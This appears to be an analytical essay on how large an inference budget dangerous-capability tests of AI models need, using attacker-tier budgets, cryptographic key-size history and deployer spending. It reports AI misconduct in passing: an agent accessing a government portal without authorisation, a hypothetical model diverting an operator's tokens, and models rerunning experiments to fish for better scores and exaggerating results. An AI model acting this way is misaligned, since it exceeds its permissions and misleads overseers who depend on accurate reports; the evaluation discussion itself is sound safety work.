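Together, these trends mean that a fixed dollar cap becomes more generous for abilities models already have but may become too small for new ones. Safety thresholds usually concern new abilities, so a tester can't assume that last year's dollar cap will be enough because prices have fallen.

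### Converting a million dollars into tokens

The basic conversion is simple:

tokens = budget / price per token

ARC Prize's latest rate for o3-preview is $80 per million tokens, so $1 million would buy 12.5 billion tokens. AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60 with a cap of 50 million tokens. If it cost $60 and used all 50 million, the rate was $1.20 per million, and $1 million would buy about 830 billion.

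This difference could change the outcome of a safety assessment. Suppose each run of 50 million tokens has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and the attacker can recognise a success. The smaller total is enough for 250 runs, which give about a 22% chance of at least one success. The larger total is enough for more than 16,000 runs, which makes at least one success almost certain.

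However, the 67-fold difference does not measure how far prices fell, because the two rates come from different models on different tasks. AISI also did not publish how many tokens its most expensive run used. If that run used only 25 million, its rate could have been as high as $2.40 per million tokens, and $1 million would buy about 420 billion tokens.

The two rates may also be based on different kinds of tokens. Suppose a model charges $25 per million tokens for output, $5 for new input and $0.50 for re-read input. A run with 1 million tokens of output, 2 million of new input and 47 million of re-read input would cost $58.50, an average of $1.17 per million. If all 50 million tokens were output, the run would cost $1,250. A tester should therefore convert the budget using the mix of tokens the model used in similar runs, instead of a single listed price.

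### How cryptographers handled the same choice

Cryptographers faced a similar problem when they decided how long an encryption key should be. A longer key takes more work to break, so the right length depends on how much work an attacker could do. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) distinguishes two ways that keys of different kinds can be equally secure. They are computationally equivalent if breaking them takes the same amount of computation, and cost equivalent if the hardware needed to break them in a fixed time costs the same.

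Two tasks that need the same amount of computation can differ greatly in dollar cost, because some computation is much cheaper. An attacker can search for an ordinary secret key with cheap special-purpose chips. In Lenstra and Verheul's analysis, breaking RSA, a system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, required ordinary PCs with plenty of memory, and they estimated that a unit of computation cost about 2,600 times as much on those PCs as on the chips. By their estimates for the year 2000, breaking a 70-bit secret key took as much computation as breaking a 952-bit RSA key but cost only as much as breaking a 682-bit one.

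Lenstra and Verheul based their main recommendations on computation because they could analyse it rigorously. The cost comparison depended on the price of a PC, which they set at $100, although newspapers advertised complete machines at prices from $0 to $450. They also described the view that an attacker's hardware is essentially free, because volunteers on the internet had supplied the computers for the public attacks so far.

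But money still entered their calculation. They started from the 500,000 Mips Years that it took to break DES, an older encryption standard, and assumed that this was out of reach for attackers on commercial users in 1982. A Mips Year is the work that one computer of a 1970s model, the VAX 11/780, does in a year. For a later year *y*, the amount of computation they considered out of reach was

500,000 × 2^(12(*y* − 1982)/18) × 2^((*y* − 1982)/10)

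The first power of two represents growth in the computation a dollar buys, which Lenstra and Verheul assume doubles every 18 months. The second represents growth in attackers' budgets, which they assume double every ten years. For 2020, the formula gives about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ Mips Years, which their table lists alongside a minimum hardware cost of $555 million for a one-day attack. So they began with an amount of computation, adjusted it for a particular year and then estimated what it would cost.

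An AI tester can work in the other direction, from a budget in money to an amount of computation, but Lenstra and Verheul's forecasts don't carry over. They could plan decades ahead because computation per dollar grew by about 1.6 times a year in their model. The price of a given AI ability has recently fallen by five to ten times a year, so a tester may need to revise a conversion when the next model comes out. Cryptographers also knew roughly how much work the best published attack would take, whereas nobody knows in advance how many tokens a model will need for a task it has never completed.

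### Stating the budget in money and in tokens

The best argument for a cap in dollars is that attackers have a limited amount of money. They can spend it on whichever model is cheapest for the job, and they have to spend part of it on things other than inference. In Kassianik and colleagues' defensive tests, for example, one purchase of a website's ownership history cost $1.29, more than half of the $2.10 cap. A token cap by itself doesn't show whether a hobbyist could afford the attack or only a government could.

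The best argument for tokens is that they make the result reproducible. Another tester can give the same model the same number of tokens next year and compare the scores, even if prices have changed. A cap in operations would work even better across different models, but others can check it only if the developer publishes the necessary details.

It makes sense to state the cap in both dollars and tokens, so that readers can see why the tester chose it and how much inference the test allowed. The tester first decides how much the reference actor would spend on inference, then converts that sum into tokens at the lowest price the actor could plausibly get for that model on that date. Assuming a low price is cautious in the same way as Lenstra and Verheul's practice of underestimating the work an attacker would need. If the actor has $100,000 and might pay either $5 or $1 per million tokens,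 the cap should be 100 billion tokens across all runs, not 20 billion.

The conversion will often be wrong by a factor of several, but that doesn't always matter. If each doubling of the budget adds *b* points to the score, and the true price is lower than the assumed price by a factor of *f*, the score that the actor could reach is higher by

*b* × log₂(*f*)

At 5 points per doubling of the budget, the model in the earlier example, which scored 55% at the cap, was three doublings short of the 70% threshold. It would still fall short as long as the actor's tokens cost more than an eighth of the assumed price. At o3-preview's average gain of 1.6 points per doubling, the assumed price would have to be more than 600 times too high to change the conclusion. If the model had scored 68%, with 5 points per doubling, overestimating the price by about a third would be enough to change it.

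The report should also include the date, the prices, whether the count includes re-read text, and how much the runs actually used. AISI asks testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time so that readers can tell a weak model from a restrictive test. With these details, a reader who thinks the attacker would pay half as much per token can recalculate the budget. If the new budget is above the cap, the reader can estimate the score from the curve or ask for a longer test.

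## What a plausible attacker could and would spend

A price per token converts a sum of money into a token cap, but the tester still has to choose the sum. When the concern is misuse, testers usually base it on a plausible adversary, meaning the best-resourced attacker the risk assessment covers. How much this attacker would spend depends on their wealth, what they expect to gain, and whether they have a cheaper way to get it. An intelligence agency, for example, almost certainly wouldn't spend $10 million on breaking into a dentist's office, even though it could afford to.

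### Attempts, targets and campaigns

Suppose a criminal group has $1 million for inference and plans to extort 100 companies, with ten attempts to break into each. That comes to $10,000 per company and $1,000 per attempt. A tester could defend any of these three sums as the cap for one run, although the highest is a thousand times the lowest, or about ten doublings. Ten doublings would add about 16 points to a test score at o3-preview's average gain of 1.6 points per doubling, and about 50 at the 5 points per doubling of the earlier example.

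The right sum depends largely on whether the attacker can reuse the result of a run. If the group has to start afresh with each company, it has $1,000 for each attempt, unless it puts everything into the richest target instead. But if a single run could find a flaw in software that all 100 companies use, the group has good reason to spend most of the $1 million on that run, even though no single company is worth that much. RAND, a US research organisation, makes a related point about states in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). States reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them far less than it would cost an attacker starting from nothing.

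Even when $1,000 per attempt is the right cap, a few attempts are not an adequate test. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The group's 1,000 attempts would then produce ten break-ins on average. A tester who made 50 attempts at the same cap would have a 60% chance of seeing no break-in. The tester would need about 300 attempts, at a cost of $300,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

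### Published tiers of attackers

RAND consulted security experts and sorted attacks into five categories by the resources behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reprint the definitions:

| Type of operation | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempt | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
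| Professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Standard operation by a leading state | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders, such as disgruntled employees, in the same category as crime syndicates. Insiders have much less money but already have access to the organisation.

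These categories describe operations rather than attackers, so one state can appear in both of the last two rows. The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, which would cost over $1 billion if each used its full budget. That is roughly in line with the public figures RAND collected. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates for North Korea run from $400 million to $800 million a year.

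The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a category very close to RAND's crime syndicate, called "non-state external threats". These attackers are comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals and spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says developers must specify which threat actors their security measures are meant to stop.

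The definitions in RAND's report and the Code are meant for protecting model weights from theft. RAND left misuse of legitimate access to models outside its scope, and treated the cost of running a stolen model as minor, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Using the same sums as inference budgets therefore extends them beyond their original purpose. The fit is imperfect because RAND puts money and skill on one scale, so an attacker with $1 million also has ten professionals. AI might help most when an attacker has the money but not the professionals, and none of the five categories describes that attacker. A tester can borrow RAND's sums but has to make a separate assumption about skill.

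Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, writes in his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026) that a dedicated state "can easily spend $10M on inference", while safety tests typically use less than $100. The gap is a factor of 100,000, or about 17 doublings. Brown's $10 million is a round number, but RAND's categories give some idea of how realistic it is. It is 1% of the budget of a top-priority state operation, so a state could easily spend it on the few targets it cares about most. But it is the entire budget of a standard operation, so spending it on inference would leave no money for anything else.

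Estimates for states are also the least certain. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, partly because states keep their capabilities secret. RAND's experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers could do than about what states could. I would therefore trust a ceiling claim about a crime syndicate more than one about a state, unless the latter leaves a very wide margin.

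### How cryptographers used attackers' budgets in 1996

Lenstra and Verheul based their key lengths on an amount of computation. Five years earlier, in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) had started from attackers' budgets. They listed several kinds of attacker, estimated what each could spend on hardware and calculated how long each would take to find a key by trying possible keys one after another. DES, still the US standard at the time, had a 56-bit key.

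| Attacker | Hardware budget | Average time to find a DES key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker | Scavenged computer time | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Lone hacker | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days, or 3 hours with custom chips | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 13 hours, or 6 minutes with custom chips | 70 bits |
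| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds with custom chips | 75 bits |

The times follow from the speed of the chips. For $10,000, a small business could buy 25 off-the-shelf chips that each tried 30 million keys a second. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, and on average the attacker has to try half of them:

2⁵⁵ / (25 × 30,000,000) ≈ 48 million seconds ≈ 556 days

Blaze and colleagues also considered what an attacker would be willing to pay. They thought an agency would struggle to justify a $300 million machine for one target. But the machine could find a DES key every 12 seconds, so over a three-year working life each key would cost only $38. A 75-bit key takes 2¹⁹ times as much work, so the same machine would find about five a year, at $19 million each. At that price, they wrote, the victims "would have to be fat targets indeed". So a 75-bit key would not have stopped a determined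 agency in 1995, but most targets would not have been worth the money. Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 90 bits for new systems, to allow for 20 years of cheaper computing.

The estimates could soon be checked against a real machine. In 1998 the EFF, a digital rights group, built a DES-breaking machine in less than a year for under $250,000. The RFC Editor's *Security Implications of Using the Data Encryption Standard (DES)* puts its average time to find a key at about 4.5 days. The machine won its first public contest in 56 hours. Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, records that it had searched 24.8% of the possible keys by then. At that rate, searching half the keys, as an average search does, would have taken about 4.7 days, which is consistent with the 4.5-day figure.

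Blaze and colleagues had estimated that an attacker with $300,000 could break DES in 19 days with off-the-shelf chips and in 3 hours with custom ones. EFF's machine was about four times faster than the first estimate and 36 times slower than the second. One likely reason it was so much slower than the second is that the whole cost of the design went into a single machine. But Blaze and colleagues were right that a corporate department could afford to break DES. Less than six weeks before EFF announced its machine, a senior US Department of Justice official had denied that the FBI could do it, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

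Blaze and colleagues also predicted that within ten years a $10,000 machine would find a DES key in less than a week. SciEngines reported in March 2007, a little over 11 years later, that its COPACOBANA machine took 6.4 days on average to find a key. If that machine cost about $10,000, the prediction was off by only about a year.

The estimate for scavenged computer time proved the least accurate. Blaze and colleagues had said that a hacker relying on such time could not feasibly break DES, but early in 1998 the volunteer network distributed.net found a DES key in 39 days. By Clayton's figures, it tried an average of 19 billion keys a second, close to the 22.5 billion of the $300,000 off-the-shelf machine. Distributed.net was a large network, not a lone hacker, but anyone who had classified attackers only by budget would have put it near the bottom of the table.

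### From a total budget to an inference budget

An attacker's budget also has to cover people, servers and other purchases. Suppose a syndicate with $1 million employs ten professionals for four months at $10,000 a month each and spends another $100,000 on servers. That leaves $500,000 for inference. A tester who ignored these costs and used the full $1 million would double the inference budget, which adds 5 points at the rate in the earlier example. This errs on the side of caution, and the error is much smaller than the one from confusing the budget for an attempt with the budget for a campaign.

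The calculation is less clear for states. At $100,000 each, 100 people would use up the $10 million budget of a standard operation in a year. But a state pays its permanent staff whether or not it launches the operation, and if a model can do some of their work, the state can spend more on inference and less on people. Allowing the full $10 million for inference therefore seems safer for states too.

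Profit-seeking attackers have another limit. If a run costs *c*, has a chance *p* of success and would bring in *G*, it is worth paying for only if

*c* < *p* × *G*

Suppose a break-in would bring in $200,000. A $1,000 run with a 1% chance of success has an expected gain of $2,000, so it is worth trying. If a $20,000 run had a 20% chance, its expected gain would be $40,000, making it the better choice. The best budget therefore depends on the score-budget curve, which the tester may not know. But no run that costs more than $200,000 makes sense, even if success is certain, however rich the attacker is. A tester who can estimate the gain can therefore use it as a cap without knowing the chance of success. If the attacker can reuse the result, the gain has to include what the attacker would get from all the targets it opens up.

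This limit doesn't apply to a terrorist group that wants to kill people or a state that wants military secrets. For them, the cap should be closer to what they could afford.

Attackers who use other people's computers may pay almost nothing. Blaze and colleagues describe two French students who broke a 40-bit key in a few days with idle time on their school's machines, at no cost to themselves or the school. Someone with a stolen account for a commercial AI model is in a similar position. Their budget depends mostly on how much the account can spend and how soon somebody notices:

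usable budget = spending per day × days until somebody stops it

An account that can spend $5,000 a day for four days provides $20,000 of inference, 20 times the total budget of an amateur in RAND's categories. Amateurs could plausibly get such an account. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed credentials as a feasible way in even for the weakest attackers. They were assessing the theft of AI developers' research secrets, but people can be just as careless with the passwords to paid accounts.

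Developers can use spending limits and monitoring to reduce an attacker's inference budget. If a claim about a model's maximum capability relies on these measures, the report should say so, because they don't restrict an attacker who runs downloaded weights on hardware they own or have hijacked.

### What the HAWK attack cost

Records of what difficult work has cost can help a tester judge whether a cap is reasonable. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), for example, describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of finding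 a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet, so a real attacker would have gained nothing.

In RAND's categories, $100,000 is ten times a professional opportunist's budget and a tenth of a syndicate's. A test capped at $10,000 might have ended before the model found anything. Brown's typical safety test costs under $100, less than a thousandth of what this project cost.

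A second project cost about the same. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800, though the attack is still far from practical. The model wrote about a billion tokens. Anthropic's researchers then spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the result and write it up. At an assumed $100 an hour, 300 hours of that work would add $30,000 to the cost. Checking the HAWK attack was much easier, because the researchers could run it and see that it worked. The share of a budget spent on people therefore depends partly on how hard the results are to verify.

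These sums probably understate what an attacker should expect to pay for a success, because both come from projects that succeeded. On three other algorithms, Anthropic found only improvements of less than tenfold. If one project in five succeeded and each cost $100,000, an attacker would spend an average of $500,000 per success.

The AES result took a researcher's persistence as well as money. At first Mythos Preview made no serious attempt at the problem because it treated an improvement as impossible, and the researcher had to keep pushing it to look for new ideas. Someone who accepted the model's first answer would have spent much less and found nothing.

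### Why not hire experts instead?

An attacker with $10 million could hire 50 specialists for a year at $200,000 each. If those specialists could do the job, it may not matter much that a model can also do it for $10 million, since the attacker was already dangerous. This is a serious objection to treating a model's success at a very high budget as evidence of added risk. The objection applies much less to a failure at that budget, which is also evidence about what attackers with less money and no more skill could do with the model.

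The objection is most convincing when the attacker is a state. A state that already employs hundreds of hackers or weapons scientists gains little from a model that only matches them. For other attackers, and for some state operations, a model may still have advantages over hired experts.

**Speed.** Mythos Preview took 60 hours to find a weakness in HAWK that reviewers had missed in two years. The comparison overstates the model's advantage, since the reviewers had other work to do. But speed is valuable in hacking, because the defender may fix a flaw before the attacker can use it. It matters less for a biological weapon if production and testing in a laboratory take months, since saving a few weeks on the design would then make little difference.

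An attacker with enough computing power can start 1,000 copies of a model at once, whereas recruiting 1,000 hackers would take a long time. This scale is most useful to criminals whose income grows with the number of victims, as in extortion or fraud. It could also help a state that has the money for more operations but not the staff. Scale adds much less when one success would be enough, as it might be for a terrorist group with a biological weapon.

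**Secrecy.** A group that recruits experts for a mass killing has to tell at least some of them what it wants, and any of them might go to the police. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten reports the plan is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

This makes secrecy a strong reply for terrorism, particularly with biological or chemical weapons. The reply is weak for states, which can vet their staff and punish leaks. It is also stronger when the attacker runs the model on their own hardware than when they use a commercial service, whose provider may notice suspicious requests.

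Some experts are unavailable at any price, because there are too few of them or they would refuse. The researcher who worked with Mythos Preview on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and contributed mostly project management, so $100,000 of inference replaced a rare skill. The same could happen in other areas of hacking where a computer can check whether an attack works. It is less likely for the practical side of biological weapons, because a model can't supply manual laboratory skill, but a model could still replace scarce expertise in the design work.

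Falling prices weaken the objection for all these threats. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, something that costs $10 million today would cost $1 million to $2 million in a year and $100,000 to $400,000 in two. Brown suggests that prices could fall much faster. A crime syndicate that could never have hired the 50 specialists might then be able to afford the model. Prices may fall more slowly, though, for long and difficult attacks.

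A tester can account for the objection by reporting the lowest budget at which the model succeeded and comparing it with what experts would charge for the same work. If the model succeeds for $50,000 where specialists would charge $2 million, many more people can afford the attack. If the model needs $5 million for the same job, the objection is largely right for now, except where the attacker needs speed, scale or secrecy that the specialists can't offer.

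## When a deployer's spending sets the cap

Some risks that developers test for do not require an attacker. A model might act against the wishes of the person running it, for instance by entering a computer system without permission. It might also speed up AI research inside the company that built it, until new models arrive faster than anyone can test them. In both cases, a deployer trying to get ordinary work done pays for the inference. A test for these risks should therefore allow at least as much inference as deployers give the model in normal use, which is close to what the EU's Code of Practice calls the "expected use context".

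Linford (2026), in *An OpenAI agent reached Canberra as AI oversight emerges*, relays a BBC report that in June an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation, apparently with no attacker involved. A model that misbehaves like this has no money of its own, so it uses the operator's tokens. As with a stolen account, its budget depends on how soon somebody notices. If a company spends $1 million a day on agents and a model diverts 1% of that for 30 days before anyone notices, the model gets $300,000 of inference, three times the cost of the HAWK attack. That inference would be less useful to the model if it were split across thousands of short runs that couldn't share what they learned.

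### What developers give their own models

For AI research, the largest deployer may be the developer. AISI's *Technical primer* describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. AISI warns that this speed-up could outpace work on measuring capabilities and building safeguards. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects the trend to lead to a system that can design its own successor, "given enough compute", so its prediction depends partly on the developer's budget.

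According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three models the company released in July reached its High threshold in AI self-improvement, which is a claim about the models' maximum capability. OpenAI was already using them heavily in its own research. The Decoder reports that the flagship model, Sol, post-trained the smaller Luna by itself from a fairly vague prompt. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves.) In November, Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that top researchers were running up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents.

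At that rate, one researcher spends $115,000 in a five-day week, more than the whole HAWK project cost. This is the top of the range, and it presumably pays for many runs, so any single run may have received less than $23,000. The agents also fall well short of replacing the researchers. They finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software. Still, a self-improvement test that stops at $100 per task covers very little of what these researchers do in a day.

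Developers could spend far more than this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and service to customers together. The share that goes to research can also grow. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments, because an idea is worth little until somebody tests it. One version of the argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

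software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If the company also doubles its research compute, the rate of progress doubles. A cap based on last year's spending would not account for this increase in compute.

Outsiders rarely know these budgets. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate compute. The compute figures would help most in choosing a cap.

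An evaluator with enough access doesn't have to guess the budget, because it can look at what the models achieved with the inference they actually got. METR spent 11 weeks doing this at Anthropic. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the extra research compute. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

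METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Evidence from real use reflects the deployer's full budget, which a capped test may not. But this evidence comes late; METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

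### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

Developers also decide how much inference their customers can easily use. Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google had published a model card, which summarizes safety and performance, for an earlier version (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025). With Gemini 3, Google told subscribers to select Deep Think in the prompt bar and Gemini 3 Pro in the model menu, as if Deep Think were a setting. On 12 February 2026, Google released a major upgrade to Deep Think without a new model card. The upgrade scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

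Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, asked where Google's safety report for the upgrade was. He wrote that, given the jump in capabilities, it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one". He also complained that a company that publishes nothing can escape the scrutiny that falls on companies that disclose risks. After correcting an initial statement, Google said that its safety framework did not require a new report for the upgrade, but that it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share the results soon.

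Brown, who works for a competitor, thought the critics were missing the real problem, which was that base models were tested at low budgets. Brown argued that anyone willing to build software around existing models and pay for more inference could already go well beyond Deep Think. Brown suggested asking what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of inference and very good supporting software. If that were normal practice, Brown argued, the release of Deep Think would probably have made little difference to safety, apart from giving casual users easier access to such software.

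That exception may matter more than Brown acknowledged. Someone has to work out how to spend $1,000 usefully on one question, and a product that does this for every subscriber lets ordinary users do more, even if an expert could already have done the same.

Brown's argument also wrongly assumed that the upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released about a week later, as Swagath (2026) reported in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*. Without Deep Think, the new model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.96 per task according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. Of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the upgraded Deep Think, 46 came with the new model and only 7.5 with the mode, so testing Gemini 3 Pro at a higher budget would not have replaced testing the new model. Although Brown was right about how developers should test, the critics were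 right about this release, because subscribers got a much stronger model about a week before Google published any safety results for it.

Those results appeared in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model's card. The company ran most of its safety tests in Deep Think mode and found that the model stayed below the critical level in every area. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the model averaged 1.27 times the human reference score, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In cybersecurity, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once the testers accounted for inference costs, and it showed no sign of greater ability even at high levels of inference. A more expensive mode is therefore not always more dangerous. But the card gives no budget in tokens or dollars for these tests, so readers can't compare them with Brown's $1,000.

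### Two tests with larger budgets

Many software benchmarks allow $1 to $10 of inference per task, but a long piece of ordinary software work can use much more. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. One run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. A $10 cap would have stopped the gotree run after 4% of its spending.

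Most attempts in the original study had a budget of 1 billion tokens, 400 times the 2.5 million that AISI allowed per task in some of its earlier cyber tests. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion. Even with budgets this large, the best score was 56% and every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder. The programs are open source, so models may have seen the original code in training, but they also succeeded on several programs that showed no sign of memorisation.

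The results were much weaker when Epoch AI asked models to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new post-training method. Their results were compared with those of a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

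At an assumed $3 an hour, 3,000 GPU-hours cost $9,000, less than half of the highest daily bill for an OpenAI researcher's agents. So the test doesn't show what the models could do with a developer's budget. There is some reason to doubt that more money would have helped, though, because the models were already spending it on noise. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still couldn't match it, which suggests that they also had trouble carrying out an idea they knew.

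A deployer with a very large total budget may still spend little on each run, because ordinary use does not always involve long runs. In the No Priors interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown said that waiting a week for an answer isn't very practical, and that people have found it most effective to work with models in quick exchanges.

### When agents work longer than a release cycle

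In the same interview, Brown said current models can work for weeks before their scores on some benchmarks plateau. Some future runs may have no planned end. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) summarises a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent keeps working and sets itself new tasks until someone puts it "to sleep". For such an agent, a tester would have to state the budget as a rate, such as $100 a day, and then decide how many days to allow.

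A test as long as the real work may finish too late to inform a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A three-month test that began when GPT-5.6 came out would have ended in October, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, developers released new models before Epoch AI had finished writing up its test of research ability. Even MirrorCode's leaderboard limits each attempt to seven days, which would have cut off the 19-day run little more than a third of the way through.

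More money solves only part of this problem. A tester can run 100 copies of a model for a week, but that doesn't show what one copy would do after six months of building on its own work. Brown finds it somewhat reassuring that a model that needs weeks to do its best work is unlikely to improve itself overnight. But deployers have more time than testers, because they can keep using a model long after its release.

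A developer can, however, limit how long its own agents run. If it has tested a model for two weeks, it can stop its agents and clear their memory every two weeks until it completes a longer test. Its claim about the model's maximum capability then covers the budget the agents will get.

### When a wage sets the cap

An employer usually wants to know whether a model does a job more cheaply than a person. The cap for that question is what the person would be paid for the job. ARC Prize made a similar comparison between the cost of o3-preview and the $5 per task it paid people. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 2 to 17 weeks of work on gotree would cost $8,000 to $68,000. An employer could have spent roughly 30 to 270 times the model's $251 cost before a person became cheaper.

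The wage is only an upper limit on spending. As with a profit-seeking attacker, an attempt is worth making only if it costs less than the expected gain, here the chance of success times the wage saved. That cost includes the time people spend checking the model's work. In Epoch AI's test of research ability, both models exaggerated their results, so researchers had to check every submission. If checking takes a specialist several days, it could cost more than the inference.

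An employer, an attacker and a developer can therefore test the same model on the same task and reach different conclusions. In a hypothetical example, the task is to find a serious flaw in a widely used file-compression program. The model succeeds 20% of the time with $1,000 of inference, and each doubling of the budget adds 7 percentage points. A security firm could hire a specialist who would certainly find the flaw for $8,000. A criminal group has $64,000 for inference and expects to earn much more than that from the flaw. The model's developer runs the program on the servers that hold its model weights, and would pay about $1 million to find the flaw before anyone else does.

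| Who is asking | Cap | Chance of success | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | $8,000 | 41% | The model can't replace the specialist |
| Attacker | $64,000 | 62% | The model will probably find the flaw |
| Developer | $1,024,000 | 90% | The model will almost certainly find the flaw |

The employer would lose money by spending $8,000 on the model, because a 41% chance of saving $8,000 is worth only $3,280. A $1,000 attempt is still worthwhile if checking costs little, since a 20% chance of the same saving is worth $1,600. But if the developer relied on the employer's test to decide whether the model was safe to release, it would estimate the criminals' chance of success at 41% when the actual chance was 62%.

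## How scores change above the usual cap, and how to project further

In the file-compression example, the model's chance of success kept rising up to $1 million. If it had levelled off at $8,000, the criminals and the developer would have had the same 41% chance of success as the employer, and one test capped at $8,000 would have served all three. The choice of cap matters when the score would still rise between the cap and what the reference actor can spend. Tests with unusually high caps suggest that such rises are common in hacking and mathematics, less common in software repair, and rare in medical advice.

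### Hacking tests with higher caps

AISI has often given a model five attempts at each of its short hacking tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular reported tests with much higher caps. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each consisting of one action by the model and the reply it gets. Runs this long produce more text than a model can take in at once, so AISI's software condensed the earlier history of each run, and Irregular did something similar.

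Success rates rose for older and newer models, and the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A tester with a cap of 10 million, four times the older setting, would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. The increase to 50 million is 2.3 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 3.4% of the tasks. AISI also found that each doubling raised the success rate by about the same amount, as in the straight-line formula from the first section. But it had too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and it warns that more runs could shift the curves.

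Longer attacks show a similar pattern. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on two simulated networks. The attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the attack on an industrial control system has seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no special skill from the person running the model. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the company attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

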